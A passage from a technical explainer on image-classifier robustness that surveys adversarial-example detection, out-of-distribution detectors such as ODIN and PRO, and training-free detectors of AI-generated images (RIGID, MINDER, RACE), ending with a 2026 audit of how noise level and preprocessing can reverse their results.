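Zhao and colleagues respond to the high-confidence attack by arguing that it needs larger changes, which people are more likely to see. This argument is weak for an ordinary classifier. Carlini and Wagner's altered CIFAR-10 images evaded all ten detectors and still looked the same as the originals. In Redgrave and Czajka's study, a perturbation of 1/255 defeated an ordinary bird classifier almost completely, and people were still poor at spotting perturbations twice that size.

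The detector is much harder to evade when the classifier is adversarially trained, because the attacker needs a large change just to fool the classifier. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of L2 norm up to 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at $\kappa = 0$, on 21% at $\kappa = 10$, and on none at 15 or above, because the norm limit was too small to produce such confident errors. With the detector, it succeeded on none at $\kappa = 0$ and on at most 3% at any setting. When they let the perturbation grow until an airplane passed as a cat, the outline of a cat was visible.

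Tramèr's reduction shows what this result would imply if it held against every attack. Suppose the network labels 87.3% of clean images correctly, as Mądry and colleagues reported for theirs, and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of those. With 3% lost to the attack, about 76% of images would be safe up to 1.6, which implies a slow classifier with about 76% robust accuracy at 0.8. The robust models in Bunzel's comparison average 76.4% at 0.5, and the best has 87.28%. The result is therefore conceivable, but it is a lot to expect from a 2017 training method and a step counter, and the attack behind it was never optimized against the step count.

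## Using small perturbations to spot AI-generated and unfamiliar images

Re-attacking an image can reveal tampering. A defender can also perturb an unattacked image to test whether it is a photograph or AI-generated, or whether it shows something the classifier was trained to recognize. Some detectors compute this perturbation from a network's gradient, as an attacker would, and others add random noise. The gradient-based perturbation measures how much the network's output changes in the most sensitive direction, while random noise measures the output's average sensitivity over all directions.

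Both kinds of probe have produced good results on some image collections, but neither is reliable on all of them. The best-known random-noise detector can rank one generator's pictures as more authentic than real photographs.

### ODIN

The simplest out-of-distribution detector flags an image when the classifier's top probability is low. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved on it with ODIN, which makes two changes and needs no retraining. The first is to divide the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

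$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}} .$$

An ordinary softmax has $T = 1$, while ODIN typically uses $T = 1{,}000$. Suppose the robin–cat–dog classifier gives a photograph of a dog logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and −3 for robin, and gives a photograph of a teapot logits of 4 for robin and 2 for each of the others. At $T = 1$, the teapot has the higher top probability, 78.7% against 73.1%. At $T = 1{,}000$, the dog has the higher top probability, 33.42% against 33.38%. The difference is tiny, but a detector can separate the two images with a threshold between those values.

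At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 4 for the dog and 2 for the teapot. Liang and colleagues found that this average tends to be larger for familiar images. The gaps also tend to be more uneven for these images, because a dog looks more like a cat than like a truck. With an ordinary softmax, that unevenness lowers the score, because a single logit close to the top one is enough to pull the top probability down.

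The second change is a small gradient step that raises the top score:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big) .$$

This step is FGSM with the sign reversed, and it needs no label. ODIN treats the image as familiar if $S(\tilde x;T)$ is above a threshold. In one of the main experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 0.0012, or about 0.3/255. An 8-bit file could not store a change this small, but the defender can pass the altered values straight to the network.

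To a first approximation, the step raises the log of the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even when an unfamiliar image starts with the same score. In the earlier two-class example, the sum was about 150, so a step of 0.0012 would widen the gap between the two logits by 0.18. If the sum for a teapot were only 60, its gap would widen by 0.07. Attackers exploit this sensitivity, but here it helps identify familiar images.

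In the original ODIN experiments, Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that a network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Using the top probability alone, the network also accepted 34.7% of images cropped from TinyImageNet. ODIN reduced this to 4.3%, but it helped little when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones. For a network trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

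These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues also tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, which a defender would not normally have, although they report that the choice of images made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses the step size without unfamiliar images.

### Where ODIN stands now

On harder tests, ODIN often does no better than the baseline, which uses only the top class probability. *RankOOD* (2025) compared the two on ImageNet classes. ODIN wrongly accepted 66.8% of unfamiliar images that resembled the known classes, compared with 54.8% for the baseline. On clearly different images, the two were about equal, at 34.2% and 35.4%. The generalized version of ODIN accepted fewer of the clearly different images (30.2%) but more of the similar ones (69.9%).

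The gradient step may not be worth the extra computation either. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the temperature usually contributes more than the step. The energy score combines all the logits and uses no perturbation. In the ImageNet results of *OODD* (2025), it had lower error rates than ODIN, both on images similar to the training data and on clearly different ones.

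In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues compared 21 detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, but did not include ODIN. They used 655 ImageNet images that annotators had originally mislabeled and that show objects outside the dataset's 1,000 classes. The best detectors mostly measured how far an image's internal features were from those of the training images. Even so, every combination of classifier and detector accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

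A newer method, PRO, still computes perturbations from gradients but reverses the direction of the step. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) use gradient descent to find the lowest confidence score near each image. They observe that the network's confidence falls more easily on unfamiliar images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PRO reduced the error rate on unfamiliar images that resemble the training images by more than 10% compared with the best earlier methods.

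This seems to contradict ODIN, which relies on familiar images being more sensitive, but both observations can be true because ODIN compares images with the same starting score. Familiar images usually start with a probability close to 1, where the softmax is nearly flat, so a small step lowers their confidence very little. Adversarial training should strengthen this effect, since it trains the network to keep its prediction stable around familiar images but not around unfamiliar ones.

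### RIGID

A detector of AI-generated images can't rely on the classifier's confidence, because a generated robin is still a robin. He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, instead measure how far random noise moves an image's features, the list of numbers a network uses to summarize a picture. They take the features from DINOv2, a large network that learned from images without labels or captions. If $f(x)$ is the feature list and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, their score is

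$$s(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+\lambda\delta)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x+\lambda\delta)\|} .$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the image's features before and after adding noise, and it falls below 1 as the angle between the two feature vectors grows. RIGID flags the image as generated if the score is at or below a threshold, which the defender sets so that about 95% of real photographs pass. The method needs no generated images and no training.

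Suppose, using invented values, that 95% of photographs score above 0.93. A photograph of a robin scores 0.96 after the noise, meaning its features turned by about 16 degrees, so it passes. A generated image of a robin scores 0.88, a turn of about 28 degrees, and RIGID flags it. A second photograph that scores 0.92 would be a false alarm.

He and colleagues show mathematically that the noise probes the gradient of a smoothed version of the similarity. What it measures is easier to see for very small noise. The similarity starts at its maximum of 1, so its first-order change is zero, and the expected drop is approximately

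$$\mathbb{E}[1-s(x)] \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes with pixel value $j$, after rescaling the feature list to length 1. RIGID therefore adds up the squared sensitivity to every pixel value. A gradient-computed probe would look for the one combination of changes that moves the features furthest. The type of noise hardly matters to RIGID, as this formula would suggest. Average precision was 85.4% with Gaussian noise and between 84.6% and 85.3% with three other distributions.

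RIGID's AUROC ranged from 0.721 to 0.939 on ImageNet-style pictures from nine generators, with an average of 0.867. It averaged 0.877 on bedroom pictures from seven generators. AEROBLADE, a training-free detector based on reconstruction error, averaged about 0.59 on both. RIGID did worst on pictures from DiT, one of the most realistic generators in the test.

### Noise for objects, blur for faces

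Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, attributes the difference to DINOv2's training. Because DINOv2 learned only from real images and altered copies of them, its features should be steadier around real images than around generated ones. Tsai, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models*, found some support for this when they repeated the noise test with eight networks on general pictures from two generators. Networks trained without labels or captions reached AUROCs of 0.786 to 0.926, compared with 0.590 to 0.723 for those trained with labels or captions. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

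Tsai and colleagues then tried the method on faces, where noise often failed. With noise, the AUROC for faces from one generator, CollabDiff, was 0.416, worse than guessing. With a slight Gaussian blur instead, it rose to 0.970. Blur changes an image only where there is fine detail to remove, and it is neither random nor computed from a gradient.

CollabDiff's faces contain more fine detail than real faces, so blurring changes them more. The size of that change alone, measured without DINOv2, separated them from photographs with an AUROC of 0.986. For faces from another generator, StyleGAN2, the size of the change was no better than guessing (0.477), but the movement of DINOv2's features still gave 0.933. Blur therefore seems to work through both the extra detail and the instability of the features.

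On general pictures, blur did little better than guessing. To cover both cases, Tsai and colleagues built MINDER, which measures how far noise and blur each move the features and keeps the smaller distance. It therefore flags an image only if both distances are large, on the assumption that at least one of the two moves a real image's features only slightly. Instead of the plain blur test, MINDER compares a blurred copy with a sharpened one. The table gives the average AUROC.

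| Probe | Faces | General pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.771 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.867 | 0.539 | 0.703 |
| MINDER | 0.853 | 0.786 | 0.820 |

MINDER is slightly worse than the better probe in each column, but a defender can use it without knowing in advance what kind of picture to expect. It still fails on face swaps, with an AUROC of about 0.53, because DINOv2's features summarize the whole picture and the forged part is small. JPEG compression considerably weakens the blur test because compression removes the same fine detail that blurring does.

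### Peaks in a diffusion model

Brokman, Giloni and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images*, also add random noise, but they measure how an image generator responds. A diffusion model starts from noise and moves step by step towards images that it assigns a higher probability. Its finished pictures should therefore lie near local peaks of that probability, while photographs need not.

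Brokman and colleagues look for a peak by making 64 noisy copies of the image, all at the same distance from it, and having Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict the noise in each. They can use each prediction to estimate the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Near a peak, these directions all point back towards the image.

In one dimension, for example, the noise $u$ is either +1 or −1. The direction of rising probability at the noisy copy, $g$, is also +1 or −1. At a peak, $g$ is always opposite to $u$, so the average of $-gu$ is 1. On a steady slope, $g$ is the same on both sides, so the average is 0. In many dimensions, the same average measures how sharply the probability peaks around the image. The full score subtracts the average steepness, which should be low near a peak, and adds a term for the model's bias towards reproducing the image.

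This method chooses its perturbation at random and uses a gradient only in the measurement.

The method averaged an AUROC of 0.835 across 20 generators, on about 200,000 images. JPEG compression lowered the AUROC by 3.45% and blur lowered it by 1.2%. The method is slow because it runs a diffusion model 64 times per image, but using four copies gave almost the same AUROC (0.828).

The theory only partly explains the results. Brokman and colleagues convert the noise, the prediction and the image into CLIP features before comparing them, so the geometric derivation no longer strictly applies. The derivation also covers only images made by the model they analyse. They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method works on images from other generators, and suggest that models trained on similar data may have similar peaks.

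On the same images, RIGID had an AUROC of 0.439. This is far below its original 0.867 and worse than guessing.

### Profiling the response to three kinds of noise

The newest method combines several random probes. Mu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, call this part of their detector Perturbation Response Profiling. They add three kinds of noise to separate copies of an image:

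- Gaussian noise
- uniform noise, in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely
- high-frequency noise, built from small checkerboards in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions

All three have a standard deviation of 1/255, far weaker than most attacks. For each probe $t$, the response $r_t$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the image's DINOv2 features before and after the noise. Mu and colleagues compare each response with those of 1,000 authentic images, using their median $m_t$ and a measure of their spread $b_t$:

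$$s_P = \frac{1}{3}\sum_t \frac{r_t - m_t}{b_t} .$$

Again using invented values, suppose that authentic images have a median response of 0.002 and a spread of 0.001 for every probe. An image with responses of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.008 is 1, 1 and 6 spreads above the median, so its score is about 2.7. Without the high-frequency probe, the score would be 1 and the image would look fairly ordinary.

The complete detector, RACE, also checks how close an image's features are to those of authentic images and searches small patches for unusual traces. It was trained only on authentic images, yet its average AUROC over six benchmarks was 0.966, the highest of the 14 detectors compared. The benchmarks include images from recent commercial generators such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

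Removing the profiling lowered the mean average precision from 95.4% to 89.8%. It fell most on two benchmarks, from 93.5% to 80.8% on one and from 98.8% to 86.4% on the other. On GenImage, a widely used collection, it was slightly higher without the profiling (93.1% against 91.8%).

The test for closeness to authentic images contributed little on its own. When Mu and colleagues removed both that test and the profiling, precision was 89.3%, only half a point lower than when they removed just the profiling. The profiling is therefore an important part of RACE, but they did not report how well it works by itself or which of the three probes matters most.

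### The June 2026 audit

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested their own version of RIGID on 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures from GenImage, 100 from each of seven generators. They changed one setting at a time. The table gives the AUROC at three noise levels, with the noise measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.3 |
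|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.553 |
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.446 |
| GLIDE | 0.973 | 0.823 | 0.394 |
| Midjourney | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.341 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.149 |
| VQDM | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.474 |
| Wukong | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.169 |
| All seven | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.361 |

At a noise level of 0.05, pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the related Wukong were more stable than photographs, so the score ranked them in the wrong order. At 0.01, the results for every generator were on the expected side of 0.5, but the result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was hardly distinguishable from guessing because the standard error with 100 pictures is about 0.03.

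The order reverses as the noise increases. At a noise level of 0.01, the average similarity was 0.9952 for photographs and 0.9948 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the photographs were very slightly steadier. At 0.05, it was 0.9465 for photographs and 0.9568 for the generated pictures. Increasing the noise fivefold made the drop from 1 about 11 times as large for photographs, but only about 8 times as large for Stable Diffusion. The small-noise formula predicts a factor of 25 for both, so it no longer holds at 0.05, and a defender cannot infer the order at one noise level from the order at another. Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's pictures are steadier because its decoder produces locally smooth images, but they have not shown this.

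In its original experiments, RIGID also used a noise level of 0.05, and it beat every rival on Stable Diffusion and Wukong pictures. A difference in scale could explain the conflict. Software commonly divides pixel values by about 0.225 before passing them to a network such as DINOv2. If He and colleagues added their noise after that step, their 0.05 would be about 0.011 on the audit's scale, close to the level that gave the audit its best results. Tsai and colleagues also found an AUROC of 0.812 for noise on GenImage, close to the audit's 0.793 at a noise level of 0.01.

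Scale would not explain every disagreement. Brokman and colleagues, who used RIGID's public code, report that RIGID did badly on several generators, including GLIDE, but in the audit GLIDE was among the easiest to detect. Which photographs are chosen and how the files are processed may matter as much as the generator.

Zhou and Wang showed the effect of processing on a second detector, modelled on AEROBLADE, by comparing pictures resized before cropping with pictures cropped at their original resolution. With one version of the detector, resizing raised the AUROC for BigGAN from 0.528 to 0.911 but lowered it for Midjourney from 0.989 to 0.834. Resizing could therefore reverse a ranking of generators by difficulty, yet many papers barely mention this step.

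File formats caused another problem because GenImage's photographs had already been JPEG-compressed, while its generated pictures had not. Strong compression appeared to improve detection with one version of the AEROBLADE-style detector, from 0.740 to 0.762. When Zhou and Wang first applied the same light JPEG compression to all the images, the improvement halved, and most of what remained came from BigGAN. The RIGID-style score changed little under compression, and it still ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong the wrong way round.

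The audit covers only seven generators, none of them recent, and one version of DINOv2. RACE uses weaker noise than any level in the audit, which should make a reversal less likely. But RACE's profiling caused a small loss on GenImage, which suggests that some of these generators remain difficult.

A defender who sets RIGID's threshold on photographs alone would not notice a reversal in the score's direction. The false-alarm rate would stay at the intended 5%, but the detector might flag less than 5% of one generator's pictures. Zhou and Wang therefore recommend checking the score's direction on every family of generators before using it. This check requires generated pictures from each family, which training-free detectors were supposed to make unnecessary.
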